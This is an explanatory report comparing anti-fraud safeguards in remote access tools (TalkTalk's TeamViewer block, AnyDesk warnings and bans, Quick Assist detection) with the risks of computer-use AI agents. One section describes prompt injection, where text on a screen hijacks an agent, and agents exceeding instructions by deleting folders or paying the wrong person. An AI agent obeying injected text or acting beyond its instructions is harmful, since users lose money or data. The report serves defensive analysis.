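# Safeguards for computer-use agents: what remote access tools teach about limiting misuse

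## How an AI agent comes to hold the powers of a remote access tool

Remote access tools such as TeamViewer, AnyDesk and Microsoft's Quick Assist let someone elsewhere see and control a computer or phone. Technicians use them to repair machines they cannot reach in person, and fraudsters use them to get into other people's bank accounts. A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen or browser and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, usually to carry out a task its user has described in a sentence or two.

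Remote access tools and computer-use agents do nearly the same job on a device, although they come from different companies and serve different customers. Both send the contents of a screen to an operator, which may be a person or an AI model, and turn the operator's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. Providers of remote access tools have spent years trying to limit what a bad operator can do, and their record is the nearest thing AI companies have to a precedent.

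### A remote support session

Quick Assist shows the usual pattern. Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users* calls the person giving support the "helper" and the person with the problem the "sharer". A session, meaning one continuous period in which an operator can see or control a device, begins with an invitation. The helper signs in with a Microsoft account, gets a temporary security code from Quick Assist, and gives it to the sharer by phone or message. The sharer enters the code without having to sign in.

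A dialog then asks the sharer to allow screen sharing. Once the sharer selects Allow, the helper receives a live video stream of the screen. To use the mouse and keyboard, the helper must select Request control, and another dialog asks the sharer to allow or deny the request. A relay service then carries video to the helper and the helper's input back to the sharer's machine. The helper now has the same permissions on the device as the sharer, except that in some cases the sharer must answer Windows prompts about administrator rights. The sharer can select Cancel control to take back the mouse and keyboard, or Leave to end the session, according to Microsoft's *Solve PC problems remotely using Quick Assist*.

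By this point the sharer has consented twice but still knows very little about the helper. Quick Assist shows only the helper's first name and last initial. It creates no log on either computer, and Microsoft cannot see the session or any keystrokes.

### An agent's loop

An agent works from a series of screenshots. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the process. The developer's program first sends the model a task in plain language. The model returns a list of actions, often starting with a request for a screenshot. The program carries out the actions in order and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. The cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Like a person at the computer, the model can click, double-click, drag, scroll, type, press a key or wait.

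Anthropic's version is much the same. The model can return several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and taking a new screenshot, and the developer's program runs them in order. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns that a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, so a developer who wants a person to approve important steps has to put the check before each action, not just before each turn.

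The loop has no built-in equivalent of the security code and the two dialogs. The user's instruction starts the session, and the product's developer decides what further approval to ask for.

What the agent can reach depends on where the program runs. Both companies advise developers to use an isolated browser or virtual machine, with few privileges and a short list of permitted sites. But an agent in an empty virtual machine is of limited use to someone who wants bills paid, and some products run in the user's own workspace. The computer-use feature in Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, works on the user's actual desktop, in the apps the user approves.

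Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, call the result "ambient authority", meaning that the agent can usually do whatever the user's account or machine is allowed to do, and can reach browser cookies, stored keys and personal files. They also measured how much of this access a task needs. On OSWorld, a set of test tasks in ordinary desktop applications, an unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files, whether a person or an agent did the work. A person helping through a remote access tool likewise has far more access than the task needs.

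### One bank transfer, made three ways

Suppose a customer has signed in to her bank in her laptop's browser and wants to send £500 to someone she has never paid before. If she does it herself, the browser sends the bank the completed form and a cookie, a small piece of data that the bank's site stored in the browser at login to recognise her later requests. Both travel over her home internet connection, from a laptop that may well have connected to the bank many times before.

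Now a helper makes the payment through Quick Assist. He sees her screen in a window on his own computer, where he clicks on the payment page, enters the payee and the amount, and presses Send. Quick Assist relays each click and keystroke to her laptop, where the browser handles them like any others. Her browser submits the form with her cookie over her connection, so his computer never contacts the bank. If the bank texts a one-time code to her phone, he asks her to read it out.

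When an agent runs on the same laptop, its program takes a screenshot of the payment page and sends it to the model. The model returns a position to click and an account number to type. The program does both, takes another screenshot, and continues until the model returns a click on Send. The AI company's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the laptop, but the bank receives a single form from the customer's browser.

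In all three versions, the bank sees the customer's own device and login, because the connection comes from her browser. This helps explain why a fraudster would set up a remote session instead of just using a stolen password, since the bank could notice a login from an unfamiliar computer in another country.

An agent may not always pass for the customer. Some agents run in a browser on the provider's servers, so the bank would see an unfamiliar machine even if the login were valid. An agent's typing rhythm and pointer movement may also differ from the customer's. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, emphasise such signals in their foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim. This kind of detection is used in the later case of the US banks and the AI agents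 in customer accounts.

### Four ways it goes wrong

**The account holder misuses the tool.** The account holder is the person with an account at the tool's provider, such as a fraudster who signs in to Quick Assist as a helper or somebody who tells an agent to send scam messages. Asking this person to confirm a harmful action won't prevent it, because he wants it to happen. Remote access tools and agents both face this problem.

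**A deceived user lets a fraudster in.** A deceived user has been tricked into granting access that they would refuse if they knew the operator's purpose. Microsoft tells its users never to accept a connection from someone claiming to be "IT Support" unless they began the contact themselves. A typical remote access fraud combines this failure with the previous one, because an account holder connects to a deceived user's computer. The same could happen with agents if a caller talked a victim into installing an agent that the caller directs, or into giving a harmless-looking instruction to an agent the victim already has.

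**Prompt injection hijacks the agent.** Prompt injection is text in a page, message or screen that an AI agent follows as if its user had written it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. It has trained Claude to resist such commands, and it runs classifiers (smaller programs that sort inputs) on screenshots to flag suspect text. OpenAI tells developers that nothing on the screen counts as permission, however urgent it looks. Remote access software doesn't have this weakness because it passes on pictures and keystrokes without interpreting them, though a web page can still mislead the judgement of the human helper using it.

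**The agent exceeds its instructions.** Even when nobody attacks or lies, the model may misread a page or form a bad plan, and then delete a folder or pay the wrong person. As a partial remedy, Huang and colleagues propose running the agent in a copy of the user's workspace and discarding the copy if the work goes badly. This can undo the deletion of a folder but not a transfer that has reached another bank, and they accept that actions with effects outside the workspace need separate control. Remote access tools have only a loose counterpart, the technician who looks through files he was never asked to open. The tool's provider did not supply the technician, whereas an AI company supplies the model that makes the mistake.

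### What the deceptions cost

Only the deceived user has left a long trail of official statistics, and even these rarely isolate remote access.

The largest figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 47,794 complaints, people reported losing $2.13 billion to tech and customer support fraud in 2025, 46% more than the year before. The FBI's definition requires only that the criminal pose as technical or customer support, so the total would also include a victim who never shared a screen but bought cryptocurrency on a caller's orders.

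In Britain, UK Finance separates "authorised" fraud, in which the account holder is tricked into sending the money, from "unauthorised" fraud, in which a third party sends it without the holder's authorisation. Fraud through a remote session can be either, depending on who makes the payment. UK Finance mentions remote access under authorised fraud, because criminals sometimes request it when they impersonate a utility, a telecoms company or a government department. Impersonation of this kind cost £36.9 million in 2025, over 18,435 cases, and impersonation of police or bank staff cost another £55.5 million. Where the fraudster makes the transfer, the loss would presumably fall under unauthorised remote banking fraud, which came to £104.4 million, again with no separate line for remote access.

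Australia publishes a separate figure for losses to remote access scams. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) puts them at A$69.9 million in 2025, down 34.1% from 2024. *Targeting scams* (2025) puts the 2023 figure at A$256.0 million.

| Reported losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: tech and customer support fraud (FBI) | $925m | $1,465m | $2,135m |
| UK: impersonation of police or bank staff (UK Finance) | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
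| UK: other impersonation (UK Finance) | £57.3m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| Australia: remote access scams (National Anti-Scam Centre) | A$256.0m | A$106.0m | A$69.9m |

The American figures rise while the others fall, and differing definitions may explain a good part of this. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin also report that remote access fraud has declined in Britain, as criminals turn to persuading people to make the payment themselves. The Australian fall calls for some caution because most of the 2025 total comes from a financial-sector data exchange that changed what it disclosed about its member banks during the year. The National Anti-Scam Centre warns against comparing the exchange's 2024 and 2025 results too closely. None of the series shows how much any one safeguard contributed.

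### Four safeguards

In abuse detection, a provider uses account, device and behaviour signals to find and stop fraudulent sessions. How well this works depends on what the provider can see. For Quick Assist, Microsoft logs when a session starts and ends, which features the parties used and any errors. An AI company receives the task and the screenshots, because its model cannot work without them. This gives it far more evidence for detecting abuse, but also far more of its users' private information. Any such system will also produce false blocks, which are legitimate sessions or actions stopped by mistake.

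A session indicator is a banner, icon or message that shows a device's owner that a session is running. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code takes control of a Mac, a notification appears saying that Claude is using the computer and that pressing Esc will stop it. An indicator helps someone who did not know about the session or who sees it going wrong, but it is less useful to a deceived user, who already knows about the session and believes it is there to help.

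A permission prompt is a request that a person must approve before an operator gains access or takes an action. Quick Assist's two dialogs cover access. Agents can add prompts for particular actions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic advise developers to have a person confirm financial transactions. A person who reads these prompts can catch an injected instruction or a model's error. It is less certain how well prompts work against deception. UK Finance thinks that warnings during payment, together with advertising campaigns, probably helped reduce losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff. It also observes that victims of investment scams who trust the payee are likely to pay despite warnings.

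As a last safeguard, the bank or app can block a payment, end a login or refuse to run while another program controls the screen. On phones, such refusals often concern accessibility services, an Android feature for disabled users that lets an app read the screen and act in other apps. This safeguard does not depend on the tool's provider, or on the judgement of a customer who is on the phone to a fraudster. Banks already use it on a large scale. UK Finance reports that its members stopped £240.2 million of unauthorised remote banking fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. But when a bank sees the customer's own device and login, it may struggle to tell a thief from a technician, or from an agent paying the gas bill as instructed. A blunt refusal shuts out all of them, as well as disabled customers whose software reads the screen aloud or otherwise relies on access to it.

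## TeamViewer and AnyDesk: a network ban, scam warnings and account bans

A bank can refuse a session it does not trust, but an internet provider can go further and block the tool entirely. TalkTalk, one of Britain's largest providers, blocked TeamViewer in March 2017 and lifted the block the next day. The German company AnyDesk has kept its tool open to nearly everyone and relied on warnings, reports from victims and account bans.

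### TalkTalk's two blocks

TeamViewer stopped working on TalkTalk's home broadband on Wednesday 8 March 2017. Users noticed that it still worked over 4G and on some of TalkTalk's business lines, according to Naked Security's *Questions linger after ISP blocks TeamViewer over fraud fears*. Silicon UK reported that TalkTalk's support staff at first blamed a technical problem. On Thursday, the company admitted that it had deliberately blocked TeamViewer and other applications.

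Two days before the block, the BBC reported that criminals in India were phoning TalkTalk customers and quoting stolen account details to sound genuine. The Register's *TalkTalk blocks TeamViewer* said hundreds of scammers had used TeamViewer to get into customers' computers. TalkTalk said on its forum that it received a "significant" number of complaints about fraud through such tools. People who needed TeamViewer for work complained about the block. One spent a morning trying to connect on three computers, then connected immediately through a phone's 4G.

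TeamViewer's *TalkTalk Imposes Extensive Traffic Filter in the UK* (2017) called the block "a drastic measure" and said the scammers were using TalkTalk's own customer data. TeamViewer's Axel Schmidt told Naked Security that by the same reasoning "you could go ahead and block email". TeamViewer had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but its point about the data had some substance. In August 2017 Britain's data protection regulator fined TalkTalk £100,000 for giving outside companies, including the Indian contractor Wipro, unjustifiably wide access to customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, according to Leigh Day's *Information lawyers welcome fine for TalkTalk data breach* (2017).

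TalkTalk never fully explained why it lifted the block. It told Naked Security only that it constantly monitors its network to protect customers, and both companies mentioned better security without giving details. At the time, ISPreview (2017) could not tell whether TeamViewer had changed something or TalkTalk had backed down. Nine months later, Mark Jackson, the site's founder, attributed the decision to many complaints and to worries about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block lawful services. Net neutrality guidelines make an exception for security, but Jackson doubted that it covered a legitimate support tool. His explanation seems more likely, because a day gave TeamViewer very little time to redesign its product.

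In December 2017 TalkTalk blocked TeamViewer again. ISPreview's *UK ISP TalkTalk Blocks Popular Internet VPN Tool TeamViewer AGAIN* (2017) quotes the company as saying it was filtering a small number of sites that scammers used to take control of customers' computers and steal from them. This time customers could ask TalkTalk's staff, by online chat or on its forum, to lift the restriction. Some subscribers found that this did not always work, and TalkTalk did not expect to offer a setting they could change themselves until early 2018.

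The second block was the better design because regular TeamViewer users had to ask for access only once, while scammers could no longer simply phone customers who had never heard of it and have them install it. A scammer could still coach a customer through the request, but this would take time and involve a TalkTalk employee. TalkTalk does not appear to have published scam counts from before and after either block, so outsiders can't tell whether the blocks protected anyone.

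### TeamViewer's changes and the Dutch figures

TeamViewer already had some protections. A connection requires the device's ID and a password, and the software generates a new password each time it starts. TeamViewer also says that nobody can control a computer invisibly, because a small dialog stays in the corner of the screen. These protections do little for a user who is deceived into reading the ID and password out to a caller. The dialog also didn't ensure that victims could see what was happening, because a fraudster could turn the screen black and change the amount of a payment unseen.

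A Dutch project that began in 2017, later known as the Rotterdam Initiative, made the black screen one of its targets. Dutch investigators kept tracing tech support scams to call centres in India, where they could do little, so prosecutors and police asked companies to make the fraud harder to commit. The Dutch public prosecution service lists TeamViewer, Microsoft, MoneyGram, the Dutch banks and an association of bitcoin companies among the partners (Openbaar Ministerie, 2021).

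TeamViewer disabled the black screen in certain circumstances and made people wait 24 hours, presumably from installation, before they could use the free version. A caller who has frightened somebody about a virus wants to reach the bank account before the fear fades, and a day's delay gives the victim time to mention the call to a relative. The Dutch payments association also ran tests with TeamViewer to see whether a bank could recognise an active session. Meanwhile, banks made large transfers more difficult, bitcoin companies made it harder to buy bitcoin with stolen money, and the consumer regulator took about 200 phone numbers out of service.

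The prosecutors published yearly results in Openbaar Ministerie's *Tech Support Scam*:

| Dutch tech support scams | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | €4.96m | €2.99m | €2.61m | €2.05m |
| Average loss | €3,167 | €2,219 | €1,770 | €1,196 |

Total losses fell by 59%, but dividing each year's total by the average loss per case gives roughly 1,570 cases in 2017 and 1,710 in 2020. Fraudsters reached about as many people as before and took less from each, as one would expect if the measures made it harder to empty an account during a session but did not prevent the session. The 2020 figures may be incomplete, because the monthly series in the same document ends that autumn.

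Later figures are harder to interpret. Politie, the Dutch national police, looked back on the coalition in a 2024 overview of online fraud. It counted just over 1,800 reports of tech support scams in 2019, 2,854 in 2021 and 545 in 2023. Losses peaked at €4.7 million and fell to €200,000 in 2023. The overview dates the peak to 2021 in one place and 2020 in another, but the prosecutors' total for 2020 makes 2021 much more likely. If the peak was in 2021, losses had returned almost to their 2017 level after TeamViewer made its changes.

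The police credit the coalition with the eventual decline, but they also write that its measures worked at first and that criminals then adapted by using other remote access tools or getting victims to make the first call. By 2024 the coalition had been inactive for some time. It's therefore difficult to attribute the collapse after 2021 to TeamViewer's actions several years earlier, and impossible to separate TeamViewer's effect from the banks'. Telephone fraud also continued. Fake helpdesk calls, in which the caller poses as IT support or bank staff, were the type of scam people reported most to the national Fraud Helpdesk in the first half of 2025, according to DutchNews' *Fraud reports surge as scammers pose as helpdesks and tradesmen* (2025). In March 2026 the police showed blurred photographs of 100 suspects on roadside screens and threatened to remove the blur, according to NL Times'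 *Dutch police threaten to publicly humiliate 100 scammers & fake cops* (2026).

TeamViewer has since begun requiring anyone who wants to control another person's device to log in to an account first, though private use remains free, according to The Star's *To fight fraud, TeamViewer now requires an account for remote access* (2023). TeamViewer can trace and ban an account, although a fraudster can presumably open another. TeamViewer's *Resolute misuse prevention* describes a trust and safety team, a form for reporting scams, and an allowlist that lets only people the user has named connect. The allowlist would suit an elderly parent whose daughter looks after the computer. TeamViewer gives no figures there for how many people use these protections or how much fraud they prevent, and the Dutch results remain the closest thing to a measurement.

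### The Reserve Bank of India's warning

AnyDesk became widely known in India through an alert that the central bank had marked confidential. The Reserve Bank of India's *New Modus Operandi to commit Fraud in Digital Payment Ecosystem* (2019), dated 14 February, describes how the fraud worked on a phone. The fraudster persuades the victim to install AnyDesk from an official app store and read out the nine-digit code that appears. He enters the code on his own device and asks the victim to grant the permissions AnyDesk requests. Once he has access to the phone, he talks the victim into revealing the login for a banking or payment app and sends the money himself.

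The Reserve Bank noted that other apps offer the same kind of access. It asked banks to make their customers aware of the fraud, but did not ask anybody to block AnyDesk. Four days later, OrissaPOST went further and told readers in the headline of *RBI Alert* (2019) never to download the app. HDFC Bank also sent its customers a warning, according to Sattar's *Online banking scam*.

AnyDesk's chief operating officer, Oldrich Muller, denied that the software was at fault. In Zee Business' *Nothing wrong with AnyDesk, users need to be more vigilant*, he argued that the fraud works only if a user grants access, and compared sharing an AnyDesk code to giving out a banking login over the phone. He promised that the app would show a security message reminding users not to share codes with strangers.

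The fraud continued. In August 2019 Eastern Mirror reported a user's complaint that fraudsters had taken 100,000 rupees from his credit card after he installed the app. AnyDesk again replied that such fraud depends on the user granting access. AnyDesk's *Abuse management* (2025) still listed theft through mobile sessions in India first among current schemes, with a link to coverage of the 2019 alert. This doesn't prove that the alert failed, since some people may have read it and hung up, but nobody seems to have counted them.

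### What AnyDesk does about fraud

In August 2020, EFRI, a Vienna group representing more than 820 victims of fake online trading sites, wrote an open letter to AnyDesk (EFRI, 2020). The group said its members had lost more than €34.6 million and that the fraudsters had used AnyDesk in almost all the schemes. It complained that commercial users could operate the software anonymously and that the company had not responded to victims who asked for help. It wanted AnyDesk either to authenticate people who start a session through a VPN, which hides their location, or to warn clearly against using the software alongside online banking.

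AnyDesk's brand manager, Lena Lohmaier, described the company's approach in an interview on AnyDesk's blog. AnyDesk had put a notice about scams on its download page and provided a form for victims to report abuse. The legal department handled the reports, and the company blocked the scammer immediately. AnyDesk also filtered out sessions with suspicious characteristics, as far as data protection law allowed, and worked with financial companies and the authorities. Lohmaier said restricting features was not an option because it would make the product worse for everyone else.

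AnyDesk's software now includes a scam warning. The most detailed public record of it is in *Registro de cambios*, the list of changes to AnyDesk's version for the Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Versions for Windows and phones may differ. The warning appears around the accept window, where a person allows or refuses an incoming connection. AnyDesk can also mark a session as a scam. One fix removed a screen-sharing option that had wrongly remained visible in marked sessions, so the mark is evidently meant to limit what the victim can grant. It is not clear from the list how AnyDesk decides which sessions to mark.

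AnyDesk corrected two other faults in its scam warning. The warning appeared so often that people could learn to click it away, and it did not appear at all if the accept window was already open. The company also twice fixed faults that let the remote person operate parts of the accept window without permission. A fraudster who was already connected could have used these faults to answer some of the prompts meant for the victim.

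AnyDesk has also made sessions easier to notice. A frame now surrounds the screen during an incoming session, and the company made the indicator for privacy mode, which hides the screen from the person at the device, more conspicuous. The list mentions a countdown before people without a licence can start an outgoing session. It also mentions a fault that had left the privacy mode checkbox active for them, so AnyDesk apparently does not intend free users to hide the screen. The company gives no reason for either limit, and the countdown may be there partly to sell licences. AnyDesk also stopped letting users choose their own name and picture, which it says was to protect against impersonation. So despite what Lohmaier had said, AnyDesk did eventually take a feature away from everybody because fraudsters were abusing it.

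Bans that depend on victims' reports often come after the money has gone. To act sooner, AnyDesk worked with scambaiters, people who pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time and expose them. In May 2023 AnyDesk (2023) announced an Anti-Fraud Taskforce with three of the best known, Kitboga, ScammerPayback and Jim Browning. When a scam call centre connects to a scambaiter's device, AnyDesk can ban the centre's devices before the scammers reach more victims. The company said it had already shut down several call centres and cut off thousands of devices.

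One joint operation with Kitboga stopped 250 devices from reaching an estimated 2,500 victims, according to QBS Software's *AnyDesk Unmasks Online Scammers In Expanded Anti-Fraud Customer Protections*. QBS sells AnyDesk, and the figure is the vendor's own. The article doesn't explain how the estimate of ten victims per device was made or what period it covers. It also doesn't report how many of the 250 callers resumed scamming within a week using a new device or a different tool.

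Fraudsters kept using AnyDesk. The security firm Silent Push later tracked a campaign that used fake British bank websites, some with a fake live chat, to lead visitors to an AnyDesk download. Another firm had described related activity in May 2024, a year after AnyDesk announced its taskforce, and the group was still registering new domains every week.

### If one tool closes, do fraudsters use another?

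TeamViewer made this argument against TalkTalk in 2017, when it had a commercial reason to. Parties with less commercial interest have since supported it. Dutch police saw criminals move to other remote access tools after the coalition's measures, and Browning predicted the same in AnyDesk's announcement of its taskforce. Criminals also have many substitutes to choose from. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, lists Microsoft Teams and Zoom alongside AnyDesk and TeamViewer in its warning about screen-sharing scams. A provider that blocked every tool on that list would cut off many of the country's office workers from software they use.

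The disruption to legitimate users is equally well documented, at least for TalkTalk's first block. One customer in North Yorkshire needed the connection for his livelihood and expected to cancel his contract if it did not return that day. He had to use whatever software his clients had installed, whereas a fraudster chooses the tool for each new victim and can switch from TeamViewer to AnyDesk by changing a line in his script.

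In TalkTalk's defence, it blocked several applications, not just TeamViewer. One reader of Naked Security reported that AnyDesk was still unavailable after TeamViewer came back. Switching tools also hinders the criminal somewhat if the next tool is worse. Dutch losses per victim fell by more than 60% between 2017 and 2020 while the number of victims held steady, which suggests that fraud can continue but bring in less money. The evidence against blocking a single tool is quite strong, but it is weaker against changes that several companies make together, or against a default block that regular users can lift.

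An account ban spares legitimate users unless the company bans the wrong person, and AnyDesk has not said how often that happens. Account bans are also no better than network blocks at stopping a fraudster from switching to another company's tool. AnyDesk therefore began exploring a shared list with Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, that would tell remote access companies when one of them flagged a user. The list was only a plan in 2023. AI companies that ban users of their agents would have the same problem, because a banned customer can try a competitor's agent.

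### Can a warning compete with the person on the phone?

A warning appears for a few seconds, while the fraudster may have been talking to the victim for an hour. EFRI's letter gives the best account of how such a fraudster works, drawn from witnesses at a fraud trial in Vienna. The caller posed as an experienced investment adviser and offered to guide the victim around the trading site. He used AnyDesk from the start, to set up the trading account and often to make the first deposit while the victim was logged in to the bank. He told victims to keep AnyDesk open whenever they spoke. Later he used the sessions to make transfers and to apply for loans in the victim's name. If friendliness stopped working, he warned that only another deposit could prevent losses.

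The usual advice, and the first rule in AnyDesk's *How to Avoid Remote Access Scams*, is never to give access to anyone you don't know. This doesn't help a victim who by this stage believes he knows the adviser. In the Indian version, the victim has already read out a code and approved several permissions because the caller asked him to. One more dialog is unlikely to stop him, because the caller can tell him in advance that it is a routine notice.

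EFRI still asked for a warning, because its members "had no idea of the danger AnyDesk posed to them". It wanted something more specific than a reminder about strangers. A message that no genuine adviser needs to be connected to your device while you bank online would directly contradict the caller's story, and it could appear when the victim opens the bank's website instead of at the start of the session. Warnings given before any call, such as those the Reserve Bank asked Indian banks to give, don't compete with what the caller is saying, though people may have forgotten them by the time a scammer calls.

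AnyDesk could largely settle how well its warning works by varying it at random between sessions and comparing how many people refuse the connection and how many later report fraud. It has not published such a test. On present evidence, a warning probably stops some people who are already uneasy but does much less for those who trust the caller. TeamViewer's 24-hour wait and its limits on the black screen have an advantage over warnings because they still work when the victim believes the caller.

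## Microsoft Quick Assist: detecting and ending suspicious sessions

If Microsoft can recognise a fraudulent Quick Assist session, it can end the session even if the victim believes the caller. Microsoft strengthened its detection after a ransomware group began using Quick Assist to break into companies in April 2024. A year later, it was blocking thousands of connection attempts a day, but it has not published how many of those blocks were correct.

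### How Storm-1811 got in

Storm-1811 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group known for deploying Black Basta, ransomware that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Microsoft (2024) first saw the group misusing Quick Assist in mid-April 2024. In some attacks, the criminals flooded an employee's inbox by signing the address up to many mailing lists. They then phoned the employee, claimed to be from IT support, and offered to fix the spam.

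The employee now had a real problem and a believable reason for the call. Following the caller's instructions, the employee opened Quick Assist, typed in the code and approved both dialogs. The AnyDesk fraudsters in India had to talk people through a download, but this caller didn't because Windows 11 comes with Quick Assist.

After taking control, the group ran a command that downloaded more software. Some of it posed as a spam filter update and asked for the employee's password. The group also installed other remote access tools, including ScreenConnect and NetSupport Manager, so it could return after the call ended. It then explored the company's network and in several cases spread Black Basta across it. By then, ending the Quick Assist session would have done little to stop the attack.

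At the end of May the group also began contacting employees through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, under names such as "Help Desk" and "IT Support". It used tenants (organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud) that it had created itself. Microsoft suspended the accounts and tenants it identified, promised to add scam warnings to Quick Assist, and advised organisations that didn't use the tool to block or uninstall it.

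### The warning and the tick box

Microsoft had added the warnings by April 2025, when it described its progress in *Cyber Signals*, a series of security reports. Before granting access, a Windows user must now read a message about the risk and tick a box to acknowledge it. Microsoft calls this "security friction" and intends it to make busy or distracted people pause.

The same report recommends a feature called "Blocking full control requests", which seems to be the same tick box under another name. The explanation mentions only warnings and a box about the risks of sharing a screen, although the name suggests that Quick Assist refuses some requests to use the mouse and keyboard. According to Microsoft's instructions for home users, a helper can still request control in the usual way.

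Microsoft hasn't said how many people refuse after seeing the warning. It may well help an employee who would otherwise click through without thinking. It probably helps less when the employee's inbox is overflowing and a caller is posing as a friendly technician, because the caller can coach them past the warning, as callers did with AnyDesk's prompts.

Experience with Teams supports this. In April 2026 Microsoft described intruders who persuaded employees to override several clear warnings in Teams, including a label identifying the contact as external and a screen offering to block it. The employees then opened Quick Assist and approved access, often in under a minute. According to Field Effect's *Quick you need assistance*, Teams already warned users about chat messages from suspicious outside tenants, but an equivalent warning for voice calls was not due until February 2026.

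### Digital Fingerprinting

Microsoft's Digital Fingerprinting system collects signals of fraud and assesses them with machine learning. If the signals point to a scam, Quick Assist ends the session automatically. Microsoft also blocks connection attempts with suspicious attributes, such as links to malicious actors or "unverified connections", a term it doesn't define.

Microsoft cannot see the screen, so the signals presumably come from the helper's account, device and internet connection, and from how closely these resemble those used in earlier frauds. Such signals can identify a repeat offender before the victim has shared anything. They are less effective against a fraudster with a new account and an ordinary connection, who at that point looks much like a technician.

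Microsoft says in its documentation that it stores no data about either party for longer than three days. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Digital Fingerprinting ties malicious behaviour to specific individuals, which would seem to require keeping data for longer. Microsoft may keep its fraud records separately or use data from its other services, but it doesn't say.

Attackers can get around account suspensions, as they can AnyDesk's bans, by opening new accounts. Field Effect saw attackers change usernames rapidly, but names such as "helpdesk" and "itadmin" kept reappearing in different tenants, so Microsoft at least has a pattern to search for.

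### What a count of blocks leaves out

In the April 2025 report, Microsoft said it was blocking an average of 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connection attempts a day, about 5.46% of attempts worldwide. Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer figure. The key figures Microsoft (2026) highlights from its latest *Digital Defense Report* cover topics such as voice phishing and email impersonation, but not Quick Assist.

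Dividing 4,415 by 0.0546 gives about 80,900 attempts a day. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many were fraudulent. If, for illustration, 4% were fraudulent and Microsoft caught 90% of those, it would block roughly 2,900 of about 3,230 fraudulent attempts a day and miss 320. The other 1,500 blocks, about a third of the total, would be blocks of legitimate attempts.

In this example, Microsoft would be stopping fewer than 2% of legitimate attempts, even though a third sounds like a poor result. The mistakes add up because there are 24 legitimate attempts for every fraudulent one. AI companies have the same problem when they look for rare misuse among many ordinary sessions.

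Other assumptions fit the published count just as well:

| Assumed share of attempts that are fraudulent | Assumed share of fraud caught | Correct blocks a day | False blocks a day | Missed scams a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 2,910 | 1,500 | 320 |
| 10% | 50% | 4,040 | 370 | 4,040 |
| 1% | 90% | 730 | 3,690 | 80 |

If 10% of connection attempts were fraudulent and Microsoft caught half of them, it would rarely block an honest user but would let thousands of scams through every day. If 1% were fraudulent, it would miss very few scams, but five out of six blocks would stop someone with a legitimate reason to connect. Microsoft would report 4,415 blocks a day in all three cases.

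A change in the count would be just as hard to interpret. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's figures, reports that malicious call attempts through Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. If many of those callers went on to try Quick Assist, blocks would have risen sharply without any improvement in detection. A fall in blocks could mean that criminals had given up on Quick Assist or had learned to get past the checks.

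It's also unclear how Microsoft counts repeated attempts. A fraudster who tries three times with the same victim might be counted as three blocks. The fraudster could then ask the victim to install AnyDesk instead, so the victim could still lose money even though Microsoft was right to block each attempt.

### Measuring whether detection works

To estimate false blocks, Microsoft could investigate a random sample of the attempts it stops, for instance by contacting the people involved. Complaints alone would give too low a figure, because a woman who can't connect to her father's computer may drive over to fix it instead of complaining.

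Missed scams are harder to count because the system treated them as normal sessions. Microsoft has a form for reporting tech support scams, and it could match victims' reports to session records. But a victim may take more than three days to realise what happened, so Microsoft would have to keep some records for longer than its documentation allows. This would make the detection easier to check but reduce the privacy of everyone who uses the tool. The count would still be a minimum, because many victims never report the scam.

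Losses before and after a change would show whether detection protects people's money, but simply comparing two years could mislead because the number of attacks also changes. A randomised trial, like the one AnyDesk could run on its warning, would avoid this problem if it also counted losses through other tools.

Microsoft has published none of these results for Quick Assist. It says it thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts between April 2024 and April 2025, but that figure covers many kinds of fraud against the company and its customers. The figure also measures what criminals tried to take, which can be far more than they would have obtained.

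### Intrusions since the changes

Some attacks still get through. The security firm Arctic Wolf observed more than 400 incidents in which attackers posing as IT staff used Teams, floods of email and Quick Assist, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *Black Basta Exploits Teams External Chat to Breach Networks*. The attackers could have malware running in under 15 minutes. We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many similar attempts Microsoft stopped.

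Patil, Birch and Tzhori investigated two more intrusions for Microsoft (*From help desk impersonation to AD CS abuse*, 2026). According to IntelFusions' *Fake IT help desk calls lead to stolen admin certificates* (2026), both began with attackers posing as support staff on Teams, who gained control of an employee's computer through a Quick Assist code. In the first case, the attackers targeted three employees and obtained login certificates for three highly privileged accounts. Such certificates keep working after the account's owner changes the password.

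Microsoft Defender, the company's security software for organisations, then cut off the attackers' session automatically. About 90 minutes later they launched a larger wave of attacks.

Defender operates separately from the checks in Quick Assist. It monitors an organisation's computers and network, including after a remote session has begun. Microsoft says that if an intruder starts moving from the first computer to others, Defender can suspend the employee's user session before the intruder reaches the servers that control logins. Movement between computers is much stronger evidence of an attack than an unfamiliar account, but it appears only once the attack is under way. Intruders typically spend 30 to 120 seconds checking what they can reach before they continue.

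### Remote Help

For support within an organisation, Microsoft recommends replacing Quick Assist with Remote Help, a paid product that checks the helper's identity. Both people must sign in with accounts from the same tenant, according to Microsoft's planning guide. A stranger who creates a tenant called "Help Desk" therefore cannot start a session with another company's employee. The stranger would first have to take over an account at that company with permission to give support.

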